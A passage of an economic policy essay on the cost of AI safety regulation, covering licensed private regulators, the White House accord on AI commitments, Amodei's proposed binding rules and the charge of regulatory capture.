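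Because the licence is supposed to guarantee the result, the private regulators compete on cost and convenience. Suppose one charges a developer $3 million a year and requires changes that cost another $20 million, while a rival charges $8 million and requires changes that cost $10 million. The developer saves $5 million by choosing the rival, despite its higher fee. Fees alone would therefore mismeasure what safety costs. Fees and the developer's own spending together would show the cheapest known way to reach the government's goal, which is what Hayek expected of competition between producers.

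Private regulators may compete by being lenient, as vehicle inspectors did in Chile. The cheapest regulator may then be the one that overlooks the most, and its low cost would not be evidence of what safety costs. Hadfield and Clark warn of this risk, citing the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the weak government oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes.

They reply that the government must measure results and revoke the licences of private regulators that fail. They think this could be easier than ordinary regulation, because officials might have to watch five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. They also think each regulator would have a reason to expose rivals that cheat. But they admit that the system can't work if a government is unwilling to enforce it, or if there are too few AI companies to support several regulators.

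The reply is convincing for self-driving cars, because officials can count crashes and see which regulator's customers cause the most. It is much weaker for biological weapons. If no attack happens for ten years, the strict and lenient regulators have the same record. Officials would have to test the regulators directly, for example by secretly giving them a model with a known weakness and seeing which ones find it.

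Licensing regulators also does little to reduce the number of firms officials must watch when it comes to the most advanced models. There are only about half a dozen leading developers, so officials who licensed five regulators would have almost as many firms to watch as before. The proposal seems better suited to the thousands of businesses that use AI for hiring or banking, because the regulators would have more customers to share and there would be more failures to count.

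### The White House accord

The United States has so far taken a looser approach with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed on September 29, 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, from December 2026, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards are due by January 31, 2027 for internal controls, which are a company's checks on its own work, such as requiring two people to approve a model's release.

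The accord could produce useful information about cost. Six companies are taking similar steps at about the same time, so what each spends should be close to its resource cost. The figures would still need adjusting for what each company was already doing.

The companies have to hire auditors a month before the standards are due, so the first contracts may cover quite different work, which makes audit costs harder to compare. A $2 million audit may be a bargain, or it may leave out work that a $10 million audit includes. The companies also choose their own auditors, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient.

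How much the standards reveal about costs will depend mostly on what they require. Standards that require only what all six companies already do will reveal almost nothing, because the companies will spend almost nothing to meet them. Standards based on the best of the six would show what it costs the other five to catch up, if auditors record the spending in the same way and someone publishes it.

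### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

In November 2026, Dario Amodei proposed binding rules for the developers of the most advanced models. Each rule would produce different evidence about cost:

| Proposed rule | What it could reveal | What would remain unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory risk assessments | How much staff time each developer spends on them | Whether a cheap assessment was efficient or careless |
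| Outside testing | Testers' fees and the delay before release | The cost of fixing what the testers find |
| Evaluators inside the companies | Running costs, refusals and delays from internal records | How companies compare, unless evaluators can share their findings |
| Government power to block risky training | What one developer loses when it has to stop | What it would cost if all of them stopped |
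| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next | What a delay costs when every developer must accept it | How much they would have earned without it |

The compulsory wait would be the most informative, because a regulator could use it to estimate the joint cost of a delay, which Anthropic's own training delay could not show. But developers finish their models at different times, so each would wait while some of its rivals carried on. To estimate the joint cost, a regulator would have to add up all the developers' gains and losses over a year or more.

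According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", the term for companies bending regulation to serve their own interests. Rules with a fixed cost can do this by keeping out small competitors. A testing department that costs $25 million a year would take about 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue from a single quarter, but half of a startup's yearly revenue of $50 million.

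This argument is weaker against Amodei's plan than against a rule for all AI companies, because the plan covers only developers of the most advanced models. A newcomer that can spend billions of dollars on training can also afford $25 million for testing. The compulsory wait would most hurt whichever developer had the strongest new model, which could easily be Anthropic.

The charge is more plausible for rules that Anthropic already follows. It pays outsiders to test its models, so a law requiring this might cost it little and its rivals more. Hadfield and Clark note that capture can also happen because regulators depend on the industry for information. That is a danger here whether the company providing the figures supports or opposes the rule.

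A regulator could test Sacks's charge against Anthropic by asking each developer for audited figures on what it already spends and what the rule would add. If the rule would add $1 million to Anthropic's costs and $100 million to a similar rival's, Sacks would have a strong case. If it would add about $50 million to each, Anthropic would be asking for a rule that burdens it as much as its rival.
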